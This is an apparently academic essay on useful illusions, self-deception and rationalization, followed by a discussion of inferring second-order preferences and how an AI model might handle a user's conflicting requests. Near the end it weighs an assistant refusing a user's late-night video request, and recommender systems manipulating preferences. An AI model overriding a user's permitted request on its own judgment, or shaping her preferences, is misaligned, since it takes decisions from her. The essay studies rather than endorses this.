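Suppose that the woman who overrates her singing does better at auditions because of it. A friend who points this out has given a rationale, which is an account of the point or benefit of a behaviour. He may mean only that the illusion helps her, but he may also mean that she has it *because* it helps her, or that the benefit justifies it by giving her good enough reason to hold it. People easily move from one of these claims to the next, although each needs its own support. If she got her high opinion of her voice from a doting grandmother, it could help her at every audition without that benefit explaining why she holds it.

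### When a benefit explains a behaviour

Elster criticized social scientists for explaining customs and institutions by their benefits. As Mongin sets out the argument, a biologist can say that Arctic hares turn white in winter because white fur hides them in the snow. Natural selection connects the benefit to the fur, since hares that were easier to see left fewer young. Elster thought social scientists have no equally general mechanism, so they need to find a mechanism in each case before they treat a benefit as an explanation.

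An anthropologist who studies a peaceful village where nobody mentions anyone else's failings may conclude that the villagers are tactful because tact keeps the peace. She would then have to show how the peace sustains the tact. Perhaps blunt families got into feuds and moved away. Mongin adds that once she has found such a mechanism, it fully explains the tact, and it no longer matters that the effect was good. If the blunt families left, tact would have become the custom even if it made everyone who stayed miserable.

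The same test applies to a single person. Rorty's nervous teacher ignores her students' yawns and so gets through the lesson. Her relief may well reinforce the habit, which would be a mechanism of the right kind. But relief comes within seconds and any effect on her teaching takes months, so the habit would persist whether or not it made her a better or steadier teacher. If someone claims that people deceive themselves because it keeps them stable, we should ask whether stability sustains the habit or only comfort does. Rorty allows for a third possibility, that some self-deception is just an unintended by-product of activities that are useful for other reasons.

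A past benefit can also explain a behaviour that no longer provides that benefit. In *The irrational project*, Griffioen (2010) describes Parker, a neurologist who specializes in Parkinson's disease. His hands tremble except when he uses them deliberately, he has begun to shuffle and stumble, and the disease runs in his family. He attributes his symptoms to stress at work. Griffioen notes that a mental mechanism behind such a belief might have helped people survive during evolution and still harm Parker by keeping him from getting tested and treated.

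### Causes that are not reasons

Parker's strong desire to be healthy may cause him to believe that he is. The desire would then explain the belief without supporting it, since wanting to be healthy is not evidence of being healthy.

Davidson thought that in many kinds of irrationality, one mental state causes another without being a reason for it. When a man exercises because he wants to be healthy, his desire causes the exercise and also shows what is good about it. In wishful thinking, a desire causes a belief but gives no reason to think the belief is true. Davidson's example is a young man who would love to have shapely calves and comes to believe that he has them. He has a reason to want to hold this belief, because it is pleasant, but its pleasantness is not evidence about the shape of his calves.

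Davidson explained akrasia in a similar way. A man throws a fallen branch off a park path into a hedge, then worries on the tram home that it may still be a danger there. He judges that going back is not worth the trouble, but he goes back and returns the branch to the path. He had already weighed his worry in making that judgement. The worry then also makes him ignore his principle of acting on his best judgement, although it gives him no argument against that principle.

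To make sense of such causes, Davidson supposed that the mind has partly independent divisions. I might grow a beautiful flower in the hope that you will come into my garden. My hope brings you there, but it is not your reason for coming. Davidson thought that something similar could happen within one person. John Heil objected that such divisions are implausible and unnecessary for explaining irrationality, though Amen's *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* defends Davidson. Correia's *From Self-Deception to Self-Control* (2014) also rejects the divided mind and argues that emotions bias people's judgement without any intention to deceive. On either view, Parker's motive produces his belief but does not make it more likely to be true.

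Davidson also saw that a mental state can cause another without being a reason for it, and that this is not always a fault. Someone may remember a name by humming a tune, which is no reason to think the name is right. More importantly, he thought self-criticism can have the same structure. When a smoker sets out to lose his taste for cigarettes, his reasons come from concern for his health, not from how cigarettes taste. If every mental cause that is not a reason made people irrational, nobody could rationally improve their own character. The difference seems to be that a belief needs evidence, whereas changing a desire may require only a good reason to prefer having a different one.

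### The man who took the drug

Someone can have an excellent reason to alter his own state of mind without acting rationally afterwards. Parfit (1984) shows this with a story based on Thomas Schelling's work on conflict. A robber breaks into a man's house and hears him call the police, who are at least fifteen minutes away. The robber gives the man five minutes to open a safe full of gold, and threatens to shoot his children one by one if he refuses. If the man opens the safe, the robber may well kill the whole family so that nobody can describe the robber's car. If the man refuses, the robber may kill a child to show that the threat is serious.

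The man has a drug that briefly makes people very irrational. He drinks some, reels about the room, and asks the robber to kill his children because he loves them. When the robber tortures him, he says that it is agony and asks for more. Threats no longer work on him, and he is less likely to write down the number of the robber's car. The robber therefore has less reason to kill anyone and may as well leave.

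Taking the drug was clearly rational, but that leaves open whether the man acts rationally under its influence. Parfit thinks that the robbery refutes the principle that, when it is rational to give oneself a motive and would be irrational to get rid of it, acting on that motive cannot be irrational. While the robber is in the house, the man would be foolish to take an antidote, yet what he does is very irrational. Parfit calls this "rational irrationality".

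Gauthier, who judged dispositions rather than single acts, replied that the man's wild behaviour convinces the robber, so it benefits him and is rational on any view. This is a fair objection to the original story, but in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, Parfit (2001) answers it by adding that the robber watches the man drink the drug and knows what it does, so the man does not need to convince him. The man then burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Burning them achieves nothing and is only a side effect of the state that protects his children.

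Gauthier had also argued that nobody can consistently accept a policy and reject the actions it requires. But the man's policy requires him only to be in the drugged state. He can accept losing his manuscripts to keep his children safe without having had any reason to burn them. He differs from Sam and Huckleberry Finn, who may have had good reasons for what they did, regardless of their own judgments.

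A useful disposition can also stop being useful. Parfit imagines two men on a desert island, one of whom keeps threatening to set off a bomb to enslave the other. The second protects himself by becoming someone who ignores all threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the first threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut. Gauthier came to accept that people need not stick to a disposition once they know it has failed to make their lives go better. Parfit therefore supposes that ignoring threats had once saved the second man's life, so acquiring the habit was still worth it on the whole. It would still be absurd for him to die over a coconut because the habit once saved him. Similarly, even if ignoring yawns got the nervous teacher through her first term, that is no reason to ignore them now.

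People rarely make themselves irrational on purpose, but many have traits that they would not give up despite the harm those traits cause them. Parfit's example is Kate, a writer whose strongest desire is to make her books as good as possible. She sometimes works until she is exhausted and depressed. Kate thinks that only happiness is good for her and that it is irrational to do what is worse for oneself, so she regards these bouts of work as irrational. But she does not regard *herself* as irrational, because with a weaker desire she would find her work boring and be less happy overall.

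Kate's case is less convincing than the robbery, because it depends on her theory of what is good for her. If the quality of a book is itself worth some suffering, she has a reason to keep working on her bad days too, but there is no comparable reason for burning the manuscripts.

### Reasons for having an attitude

In all these cases, a reason for having an attitude differs from a reason that supports its content. Gauthier imagined a demon that rewards people for holding certain beliefs about rationality. Parfit supposes that the rewarded belief is that people act rationally only if they are named Bertie and wearing a pink bow tie. We would then have a strong practical reason to make ourselves believe this, but no reason to think it true.

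A second-order preference may justify acquiring a desire without justifying what the desire leads someone to do. Frankfurt's doctor has a good reason to want a craving for a drug, since it would help him understand his addicted patients, but this gives him no reason to take the drug. By contrast, a woman who cultivates a taste for cheap food to save money has the same reason to eat it.

Even the practical reason for an illusion may be weak. Correia discusses Carlos, another of Davidson's characters, who persuades himself that he will pass his driving test although all his evidence suggests he will fail. Carlos feels less anxious, and the extra confidence may help him a little in the test. But someone who expects to pass has little reason to practise, so he risks losing something that matters more to him. Correia thinks a dying patient may be an exception, because the patient has little future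 left for the illusion to damage.

If Correia is right that self-deception is involuntary, a further difficulty is that Carlos did not choose his optimism, unlike the man in the robbery, who chose the drug for its benefits. Other people can point out that the optimism calms Carlos, but this rationale played no part in his own reasoning.

### Approving of one's own illusions

Carlos could answer that he has now thought about his optimism and approves of it. But Rorty describes five policies people use to approve of manipulating themselves, and warns that each can be another way of deceiving themselves.

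People may compartmentalise their lives because they think it lets them pursue competing projects efficiently. A surgeon might refuse to think about her son's troubles while she is at work, or about her patients while she is at home. Rorty replies that we half know we cannot keep our projects as separate as this policy requires. Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde, for example, both knew the way home, and Hyde might not have been so bad if Jekyll had been less righteous.

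People also excuse doubtful habits by their social usefulness. A site manager may praise everyone's work because praise is good for morale. Rorty says that such policies, examined in detail, are often no easier to defend than the habits themselves. The manager would still have to justify praising dangerous wiring. A habit may also express someone's concerns instead of serving them. Rorty mentions Pascal's wager, the argument that believing in God is a good bet. A man who accepts the wager to calm his horror of an infinite universe may find that it reinforces the horror.

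Another policy relies on philosophy. For example, an exhausted father tells himself that raising children is essential to a fully human life, or a campaigner decides that her cause is part of her identity. Rorty thinks such people deceive themselves if they believe that the theory or commitment *justifies* their basic choices, when it only expresses them. The theory or commitment itself is not usually self-deceptive, in Rorty's view.

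We may also avoid thinking about luck by planning for what happens "for the most part". A couple opening a restaurant might think only about how a normal year goes. Rorty objects that people who plan this way hide from themselves how much depends on chance. She adds that ideas of what is normal often contain questionable value judgements that help to make themselves true. If managers think it normal for mothers to leave, they may not bother to promote them, and the mothers then do leave.

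Finally, people manipulate themselves into beliefs, desires or habits they lack, to serve an end they cherish. Rorty replies that they are often wrong about how committed they are to that end. When they bear a heavy responsibility, they also have a motive to exaggerate or play down their power to act. A man may say he is training himself to be patient with his sick mother, when he mostly wants to feel better about how rarely he visits her.

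The last of these policies is uncomfortably close to character planning. A smoker who joins a running club in the hope of losing his taste for cigarettes is also trying to give himself a desire for the sake of an end he cherishes. Rorty's replies do not show that the smoker is fooling himself, since these policies are only *sometimes* instruments of self-deception, but they do show that his approval of the plan does not settle the question. He could have a motive for approving that is not a reason for approving, just as Parker has a motive for thinking that he is well. If he kept running even in the rain, that would be better evidence that he is not deceiving himself.

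### Learning from one's own behaviour

There is a bolder defence of rationalization, the apparently irrational habit of acting first and then making up the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational. According to *When Rituals Fail*, early psychoanalysts saw rationalization as a way of protecting the ego, while the psychologist Leon Festinger later explained it by the discomfort people feel when their attitudes and actions conflict. In *Rationalization is rational*, Cushman (2020) objects that such theories explain how rationalization works but not why it evolved.

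The puzzling cases are those in which people come to believe their own rationalizations. In one experiment that Cushman cites, researchers tricked participants into thinking they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand. Participants then liked the destination they thought they had chosen more than they had before. Similarly, people think a horse is more likely to win once they have bet on it.

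Cushman calls rationalization a "useful fiction" because much of our behaviour comes from instincts, habits and social norms, which often contain useful information that we have never put into words. For example, pregnant women in Fiji avoid certain kinds of seafood because of a taboo. Most of these foods are toxic and especially risky for unborn children, but the women do not know exactly why they should avoid them. If a woman rationalizes her behaviour by deciding that the food must be dangerous, she makes up a belief that did not cause her to avoid it. The belief is still mostly true, and she can use it to work out that she should not give the food to a baby or to someone who is ill.

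On this account, rationalization is rational because it is beneficial on average and because it resembles a sound way of drawing inferences. Cushman expresses the inference with Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of certain beliefs and desires in the light of an action:

P(beliefs, desires | action) ∝ P(action | beliefs, desires) × P(beliefs, desires)

An explanation becomes more credible if it would make the action likely and if it was plausible to begin with. An example with invented figures shows when someone could learn about the world this way. A woman who has never heard of snakes thinks there is a 30% chance that they are dangerous, and then finds herself jumping back from one. If she would be 90% likely to jump when an animal is dangerous and 10% likely when it is not, she should now think it 79% likely that snakes are dangerous (0.27 ÷ 0.34). But if she would be equally likely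 to jump either way, she learns nothing from jumping and should stay at 30%.

Cushman's defence works when the behaviour depends on the facts, because the behaviour is then evidence about them. The woman therefore has a reason to hold her new belief, not merely a reason to want it, and she could know exactly how she came by it and still keep it. But the people who thought they had chosen Greece had not chosen anything, so they had no choice to learn from. The defence also fails for a smoker who lights up every morning and concludes that cigarettes must be fairly safe. He formed the habit because nicotine is rewarding, which it would be whether or not cigarettes harmed his lungs, so the habit is not evidence that they are safe.

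Cushman accepts that rationalization sometimes goes wrong. Someone who wants a biscuit, believes the biscuits are in the kitchen and absent-mindedly walks into the living room should not conclude that he never wanted one. The disagreement is about how often such errors occur. *Hard domains, biased rationalizations, and unanswered empirical questions* (2020), a commentary published with the article, objects that Cushman goes too far in arguing that rationalization is mostly right because it must have evolved for a purpose. The benefits of rationalization depend on the domain, and the commentary argues that they are unlikely in many important ones.

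This objection seems right, and it recalls Elster's. Natural selection could have favoured rationalization for some other benefit, such as making people more persuasive, and Cushman accepts that persuasion is part of the explanation. Another commentary suggested a direct test. If Cushman is right, people who rationalize more should make better plans afterwards, and training people to rationalize should improve their planning. Until someone shows this, the benefit to planning is a plausible conjecture.

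The evidence that actions change beliefs may also be weaker than it looks. Stafford challenges it in a further commentary, *Evidence for the rationalisation phenomenon is exaggerated*. One reason for caution is that in many of the experiments people choose between things they like about equally, such as a toaster and a radio, and then rate them again. A woman who chooses the toaster may have liked it slightly more all along, and her later rating would then reflect a preference that the choice did not create. The holiday experiment avoids this problem because nobody made a real choice.

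Social norms raise a different difficulty, because a norm can survive by benefiting people other than those who follow it. If Friedman's obedient wife rationalizes her obedience, she may conclude that her husband has good judgement, or that she likes being told what to do. She would be inferring this from a norm that may have lasted because it suited husbands.

### Innocent but not justified

The philosopher Lisa Bortolotti makes a more modest claim for some irrational beliefs, which she calls epistemically innocent. Such a belief brings a significant epistemic benefit, meaning it helps the person gain, keep or use knowledge, and no better belief available at the time would have brought the same benefit. Bortolotti does not say that the belief is justified or that the person has good evidence for it.

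She applies the idea to a well-known experiment in which shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the rightmost pair but said they chose it for its quality. A shopper who says that her pair is softer is mistaken about the stockings and about why she chose them. But giving a reason lets her keep thinking of herself as someone who chooses for reasons, and lets her discuss her choice with others, who may correct her. She could not have given the true explanation because she did not know that position affected her choice.

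The shopper could have said that she had no idea why she chose as she did. Bortolotti can reply that this answer would have ended the conversation, though it might also have made the shopper curious. In any case, her innocence depends on what she can know. Once a researcher tells her about the effect of position, she has a better explanation and can no longer defend the old one in this way.

Bortolotti's conditions exclude many of the benefits that people claim for self-deception. Parker's belief that he is only stressed gives him comfort rather than knowledge, although relief from anxiety might sometimes help a person keep learning. He is also an expert on the disease, so the better explanation is readily available to him.

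### Five questions about a useful illusion

Parker and the man in the robbery both do something that looks irrational and brings relief, but only one of them has a good defence. The answers to five questions show why.

| Question | Taking the drug | Blaming stress |
|---|---|---|
| Whose end does it serve? | The man's own, and his children's | Parker's wish for comfort, at the expense of his health |
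| Is the benefit real? | Yes, because the threats stop working | He worries less for now, but may miss treatment |
| Was there a less costly means? | Probably not in five minutes | Yes, he could take a test and ask a friend to come with him |
| Could he endorse it knowing how it works? | Yes, he takes the drug for its known effects | No, he could not rely on a belief that he knew came from fear |
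| Can anything stop it? | Yes, the drug wears off | Not easily, since he avoids discussing his symptoms with colleagues |

Good answers justify acquiring or keeping the behaviour, but they do not make a belief true or give a reason for everything the person goes on to do, such as burning manuscripts.

The question about endorsement is harder for the singer. If she learned that she thinks well of her voice only because it helps her at auditions, she could hardly go on believing it. But she could sensibly approve of being optimistic in general without knowing which of her opinions are too favourable. She could not then tell when her optimism had gone too far, so she would need someone else to stop it. She might ask her singing teacher for a frank opinion once a year, and promise her husband not to change teachers because of the answer.

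## How can an observer find out what a person wants to want?

An observer can't always tell what a person wants to want from her choices or statements, because people sometimes act on preferences they disown or profess ideals they don't hold. Suppose a singer says she wants a frank opinion of her voice, but cancels the yearly lesson at which she would hear one. She may want the truth but avoid it out of fear, or she may prefer flattery and praise frankness because it sounds good. Her teacher may find it hard to tell which.

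### Which choices are mistakes?

Economists have traditionally inferred people's preferences from their choices, and they call these revealed preferences. In 1938 Paul Samuelson set out to explain what consumers buy without appealing to anything unobservable. Ostapiuk (2022), in *Weakness of will. The limitations of revealed preference theory*, argues that this approach cannot recognize weakness of will, because it assumes that people choose what is best for them. Under that assumption, a smoker who lights a cigarette prefers smoking, and he has no other preference that he could have acted against.

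Some choices are plainly mistakes. A tourist who looks the wrong way and steps in front of a bus did not want it to hit her. Changes of mind are harder to classify. In *Which choices merit deference?*, Ferreira (2022) imagines Norah, who chooses an apple over a Snickers bar when ordering a week ahead but takes the Snickers when she can eat it at once. In the experiment behind this example, 62% to 82% of the people who had chosen a healthy snack in advance switched to an unhealthy one on the day, depending on when they were hungry.

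Economists have proposed several rules for deciding which snack is better for Norah by her own standards. Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel would count the apple as better only if she never takes the Snickers when she could have the apple. This rule avoids second-guessing her, but it can't rank the two snacks in her case. It also tends to rank fewer options the longer anyone watches her, because one exception cancels a ranking. Other economists count only the choices people make after deliberating, which would probably favour the apple. But people can deliberate badly, as Sam did when he decided to live as a hermit.

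Ferreira suggests asking Norah. On this proposal, a choice deserves respect if, when the economist judges her welfare, she would want herself to repeat it. If she says a week later that she would want herself to take the Snickers again, the economist should accept that, however impulsive she was, because she may think the diet was the mistake.

Ferreira regards people's answers about what they would want themselves to choose as an observable measure of second-order desires, and reports a survey by Benjamin and colleagues (2012) that collected such answers. The survey gave 929 people imaginary choices, such as one between a job that leaves more time for sleep and a job that pays more. It asked them which option they thought they would choose, and then which they would want themselves to choose. The two answers differed in 28% of 7,302 pairs.

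This suggests that the conflict is common, although both answers were about imaginary choices. The second question also does not quite measure a second-order preference. The smoker at the funeral would want himself to choose a cigarette that day, despite his second-order preference against smoking. To learn about that preference, researchers would have to ask about his desire as well as his choice.

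People may also answer dishonestly or carelessly, as Ferreira accepts, and their answers may depend on when someone asks. Ostapiuk recounts Thomas Schelling's example of a film of *Moby Dick* in which Captain Ahab begs the blacksmith not to burn the stump of his leg. The crew hold him down, and afterwards he seems glad to be alive. Schelling pointed out that Ahab would be grateful only after the pain had stopped, so his gratitude could not show that the pain was worth it. Norah's verdict on the Snickers may similarly depend on whether she has just eaten lunch.

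Ostapiuk would treat people's intentions as a better guide than their choices to what they really want. An observer can sometimes infer an intention from a precommitment, as when a smoker asks his friends to refuse him cigarettes. This is better evidence than a survey answer because the smoker gives something up by asking. But a man who has learned to be ashamed of dancing might ask his friends to keep him out of dance halls. His request would show what he wants to want, not whether he is right to want it.

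### How time spent can mislead

The problem grows when a company adjusts its product to what people do. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) compare a social media platform to a party host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping someone will take the bowl away. To show that greed is not the only problem, they suppose the platform's only goal is to make its users happy, but it judges their happiness by how long they stay.

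In one model, a user with an impulsive system and a reflective system looks at a series of posts or videos. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive system, and the user goes on to the next item without thinking. Otherwise, the reflective system decides whether to stay. It gets an average value of v from each item until it is satiated, and after each item it remains unsatiated with probability q. For each item, the user also gives up whatever else she could have been doing, which has value W.

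A visit therefore has two phases:

1. While the reflective system still wants more, the user looks at 1/(1 − q) items on average and gains v − W from each.
2. After that, the impulsive system keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average. Each costs her W and gives the reflective system nothing.

Adding the phases together gives the length of the visit, measured in items, and its value to the reflective system:

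time spent = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

reflective value = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose, with invented figures, that v is 3, W is 1 and q is 0.5. The platform then makes its content more and more tempting without making it any better.

| Chance that an item tempts her (p) | Time spent | Reflective value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| 0.85 | 0 | 0, because she stays away |

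At 0.85, a visit would leave her worse off by about 1.7. Her reflective system predicts this, so she does not open the app. The platform records her visits tripling in length and then stopping. They are longest at the point where they are worth nothing to her.

A longer visit can also mean that she is getting more value. If p is 0 and better content raises q from 0.5 to two thirds, she again looks at three items, but the visit is now worth 6 to her instead of 3. The platform cannot tell these cases apart from the length of her visit. She may also stay longer for less value when nothing tempts her. If someone stretches a useful instructional video into a dull series, so that v falls to 1.5 and q rises to 0.75, she watches twice as much as at first and gets half the value.

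Kleinberg and colleagues suggest other evidence a platform could use. It could ask people how they feel after short and long visits, or check whether fewer people visit at all when visits are longer. It could also suggest a break, which may lead people who were staying only on impulse to leave, while those who still want more will carry on.

This is a sensible use of small amounts of extra information, but it is harder than the model suggests, because the model assumes that the user knows how easily she gets hooked. Someone who always expects to watch two videos but watches six may come back every evening, so his return is poor evidence that he values his visits. The model also stipulates that the reflective system's preferences are the user's actual ones, so it cannot be used to test whether they are.

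### Asking people about their feeds

Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting whether people would, for example, reply to them, share them or linger on them. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll et al., 2023) compared the algorithm's selections with what 806 American users said they wanted in February 2023. The researchers used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the algorithm would have shown each person, and also collected the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then saw all the tweets in random order and said, among other things, whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

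Users liked the algorithm's selection slightly more overall than the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the ratings varied). But they liked its *political* tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18. The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger, by 0.47, and more hostility towards the other political side, by 0.24. Twitter had found in its own experiments that people spent more time on the site with the algorithm. For political tweets, the algorithm seems to have held people's attention without giving them what they said they wanted.

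The researchers then ranked tweets by people's answers, scoring each tweet 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and made a new feed from each person's ten highest scorers. It contained less anger and hostility than the algorithm's feed, but mainly because it left out tweets from the other side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. The researchers could reduce them by favoring less hostile tweets when scores were tied, but they had to add that rule themselves because it didn't come from the readers' answers.

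This part of the study was exploratory and used only about twenty tweets per person. Half of those came from the algorithm, so participants may have had few civil tweets from the other side to choose from. They were also younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users generally. More importantly, the survey didn't measure second-order preferences. It recorded which tweets people wanted to see, and someone who says he wants to see furious tweets may still wish that he didn't enjoy them.

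### Showing an AI or telling it

People can also find it hard to describe preferences they do not disown. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) imagine a traveller who tells an AI agent to buy the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington. The agent books one with an extremely long layover, which he would have ruled out if he had thought of it.

In a study comparing choices with instructions, 267 American adults chose between lotteries in 13 pairs, then wrote a prompt telling an AI how to choose on their behalf. One copy of the language model Claude Opus 4.5 received a person's choices, and another received the prompt. Each then predicted what that person would choose in 13 new pairs. The copy with the choices was right 74% of the time and the copy with the prompt 71%, compared with 65% for a copy given no information about the person. A copy given only two choices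 from the less obvious pairs predicted as accurately as one given the prompt.

The weakness seems to be in what people wrote. When Claude wrote the prompts using the same 13 choices, the predictions were right 73% of the time, though its prompts were also more than six times as long. Choices gave better predictions than prompts for 46% of participants and worse predictions for 28%. Excluding ties, 56% of participants handed their decisions to the more accurate copy, which was not significantly better than guessing.

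The two studies measured different things, so behaviour could do better than statements here even though the Twitter study gave reasons to distrust it. Ellis and Huang scored the AI by whether it predicted what people chose next, whereas Milli and colleagues judged feeds by what people said they wanted. An AI that predicted every cigarette a smoker would light would get a perfect score on Ellis and Huang's test, even if he wanted it to help him stop.

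For lotteries, later choices are a fairly good standard, since most people don't want to lose their preference for a safe ten dollars. Ellis and Huang leave to future research cases such as present bias, where people's choices may differ from what they say. Their results therefore support using choices to fill in details that people leave out, but not to find out which habits people would rather lose. Suppose the traveller always avoids long layovers and always buys cigarettes at the airport. An assistant could learn both habits from his past trips, but it probably couldn't learn that he welcomes help with only one of them without asking him.

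An observer who asks a person what he wants to want must still decide how much weight to give his answer. In one experiment, when AI models had both a participant's choices and his prompt, and the two pointed to different lotteries, Claude followed the prompt 67% of the time and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 followed it 49% of the time.

### One act, two readings

An observer might hope to do without asking by watching someone for long enough. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching is enough. They divide an agent into a set of values, which says how good each action is in each situation, and a planner, which turns those values into behaviour:

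planner(values) = behaviour

The planner, which turns a person's values into behaviour, includes all their biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the behaviour and has to infer both the planner and the values. But any behaviour is compatible with any values, because we can always choose a planner that produces that behaviour whatever the values are.

A man who accepts every cigarette he is offered may want to smoke and be good at getting what he wants. He may instead want to abstain but always do the opposite of what he wants. Or he may want nothing at all and accept by reflex. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what the man would do in every situation, so more observation would not help distinguish these possibilities.

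Preferring the simplest explanation of a smoker's behaviour does not settle what he values. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce both his values and his way of choosing actions. By this measure, a man who pursues his values perfectly is about as simple as one who has the opposite values and always chooses what serves them worst, because the second program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Most of us would believe something else, perhaps that he enjoys smoking, cares more about his health and gives too much weight to the present. This explanation is probably more complicated, since the program must also specify how strong his bias is and when it operates. Armstrong and Mindermann prove the point about opposite values for any reasonable programming language. They argue persuasively, but do not prove, that the believable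 explanation is more complicated.

They also describe a single act with two sensible readings. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which loses only if he holds the two remaining tens. That is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. She calls, which ends the hand. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may hope to seduce Bob by letting him win, and have judged from his confidence that he has the tens. If she wins the pot, she has succeeded on the first reading and made a mistake on the second.

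We could learn more by watching Alice when she knows Bob's cards. If she folded a winning hand, we would probably conclude that she wanted him to win. But we would be assuming that she doesn't just play badly when she knows the cards. Asking her what she wants would also require assumptions, because her answer is behaviour too. We can learn from it only if we assume that she knows what she wants and is willing to tell us.

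Researchers often assume that people err at random, but choose an option more often the more they value it. Suppose a smoker accepts 18 of the 20 cigarettes his friends offer. The usual formula takes the natural logarithm of his nine-to-one odds of accepting, which implies that he values smoking 2.2 units more than abstaining. If a cigarette gives him 6 units of pleasure, the later harm must count for 3.8, so smoking is the better choice by his own values. But the same choices also fit the assumption that present bias makes him give the harm only half its proper weight. In that case, its full weight is 7.6, and by his own values he should refuse.

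Armstrong and Mindermann saw promise in a method that starts from random error and then adjusts the planner to fit people who err systematically. Other researchers take the missing assumption from what people say. Milli and colleagues describe a method that counts passive engagement only to the extent that it agrees with and helps predict users' stated preferences. Ferreira lets people decide which of their choices were mistakes.

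Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge what others want and often agree, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind. An observer can therefore use these assumptions, but the people who share them can all be wrong. If everyone in the dancer's town assumes that his reflective side is the real one, they will treat his shame as evidence of what he truly wants and count every evening he enjoys as a lapse.

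## What should a system do when present and second-order preferences conflict?

An assistant often has to act before anyone has worked out what a person wants to want. Suppose Joan, who has slept badly for weeks, tells the assistant at breakfast that she wishes she didn't want to watch videos late at night, and asks it to limit them. At eleven that night she asks for another episode.

At breakfast Joan has a second-order preference, because she wants to lose a desire as well as to get some sleep. At eleven she may still have that preference and want the video anyway, like the divided smoker. Or her wish may have faded during the evening, so that she now sees nothing wrong with one more episode. She might type the same words in both cases. The assistant could follow any of four rules:

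- Follow her present request and play the video.
- Follow her second-order preference and refuse.
- Ask her what she wants to do.
- Enforce only limits that she has set and can revoke.

### Playing the video

The simplest rule, doing what Joan asks now, has a lot in its favour. She is an adult, it is her evening, and she may know things at eleven that she didn't know at breakfast. Perhaps she has quarrelled with her sister and can't sleep anyway. If the assistant refuses, it puts a guess about her interests above her own decision, which is what people usually object to in paternalism.

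The economist Robert Sugden gives a more general defence of present choice, which Lever (2021) examines in *A Critique on Sugden’s Use of Self-Control*. Sugden thinks it is good for people to have more opportunities, even if their preferences are inconsistent. He was responding to Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who recommend nudges to make people better off "as judged by themselves". Nudges steer people by changing how options are presented, without removing any. Sugden objects that people's preferences often depend on context, and that we have no theory for removing the context to find a true preference underneath. On this view, we have no grounds for treating Joan's preference at breakfast as her true one.

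Sugden's account relies on a continuing agent, whom he describes as a "continuous locus of responsibility". The same Joan watches the video and yawns through work the next day, and she is responsible for both. She can regret watching the video without anyone having wronged her by playing it.

Sugden accepts that nudges can help people who acknowledge a self-control problem, but he thinks such people are uncommon, because few people sign up for schemes that restrict them. Lever doubts that they are uncommon, citing a survey by Sunstein in which 70% of people agreed that they had self-control problems. Lever also points out that counting sign-ups misses people who do nothing about the problem and people who rely on willpower and fail.

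Admitting to a problem in a survey is not asking for help with it, so the 70% figure does not justify limiting everyone's videos. But Joan did ask for help, so Sugden's argument is much stronger against an assistant that limits her videos uninvited than against one that does what she requested. If the assistant always follows her latest request, she also loses an opportunity, because she has no way to set a limit.

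Following present requests also benefits any company that earns money from viewing time, and people's choices to keep watching may not make them happier. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites a randomized study from before the 2018 US election in which losing access to Facebook increased people's reported well-being. Lever argues that some opportunities reduce people's effective freedom, as when unhealthy food is so widely available that they struggle to keep to a weight they want, and would restrict some opportunities where many people share such a problem. Such a restriction goes well beyond Joan's request, because it would also apply to a neighbour who watches until two and is glad of it.

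### Holding her to the morning's wish

A limit on late-night videos does nothing for Joan if the assistant lifts it whenever she asks for a video. When the assistant refuses, the limit she requested has some effect at the hour she wanted it for.

Second-order preferences also matter for a more theoretical reason. Hal Ashton and Matija Franklin argued in 2022 that we need them to identify manipulation. Recommender systems often change people's preferences while learning them, and can improve their predictions by making people more predictable. But some of these changes are welcome. Suppose one app leads Joan to love Portuguese films, and another leads her to crave ten-second clips. Both now give her what she likes, so if we consider only her first-order preferences, they have served her equally well. Her second-order preferences distinguish the two apps, because she wanted to acquire a taste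 for the films and never wanted to crave the clips.

This is a good argument, though a conceptual one, but it covers only changes that people would otherwise have no grounds to complain about, not all manipulation. If an app falsely told Joan that her friends were waiting for her to finish a series, it would manipulate her regardless of what she wanted to want. If it used the same lie to get her to watch Portuguese films, her wish to love such films would not make the lie acceptable.

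A system might also follow the wish Joan would have if she were wiser. In 2004 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed something similar for humanity as a whole, which he called coherent extrapolated volition. A powerful AI would act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were, to the extent that their wishes then agreed. This was an early idea about what to aim for and did not include a working method. An assistant that applied it to Joan could overrule her both at breakfast and at eleven, based on what a hypothetical wiser Joan would want.

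### When the morning wish is the doubtful one

Perhaps the assistant should not give priority to what Joan wanted at breakfast. Suppose she sleeps well enough, but her mother taught her that only lazy people watch television. Like the man who is ashamed of dancing, she wants to be rid of a harmless pleasure. If the assistant refuses to play the video, it enforces her mother's opinion.

Or suppose that Joan looks after her father all day and has only the hour after he falls asleep to herself. At breakfast she planned for his medicine, her work and her sleep, but for nothing she enjoys. Her request at eleven is then a sign that something is missing from the plan, much as Emily's restlessness was a sign that she was in the wrong career. Refusing the video would take away what makes the plan bearable. The system would be more useful if it helped her find someone to sit with her father on Thursday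 afternoons.

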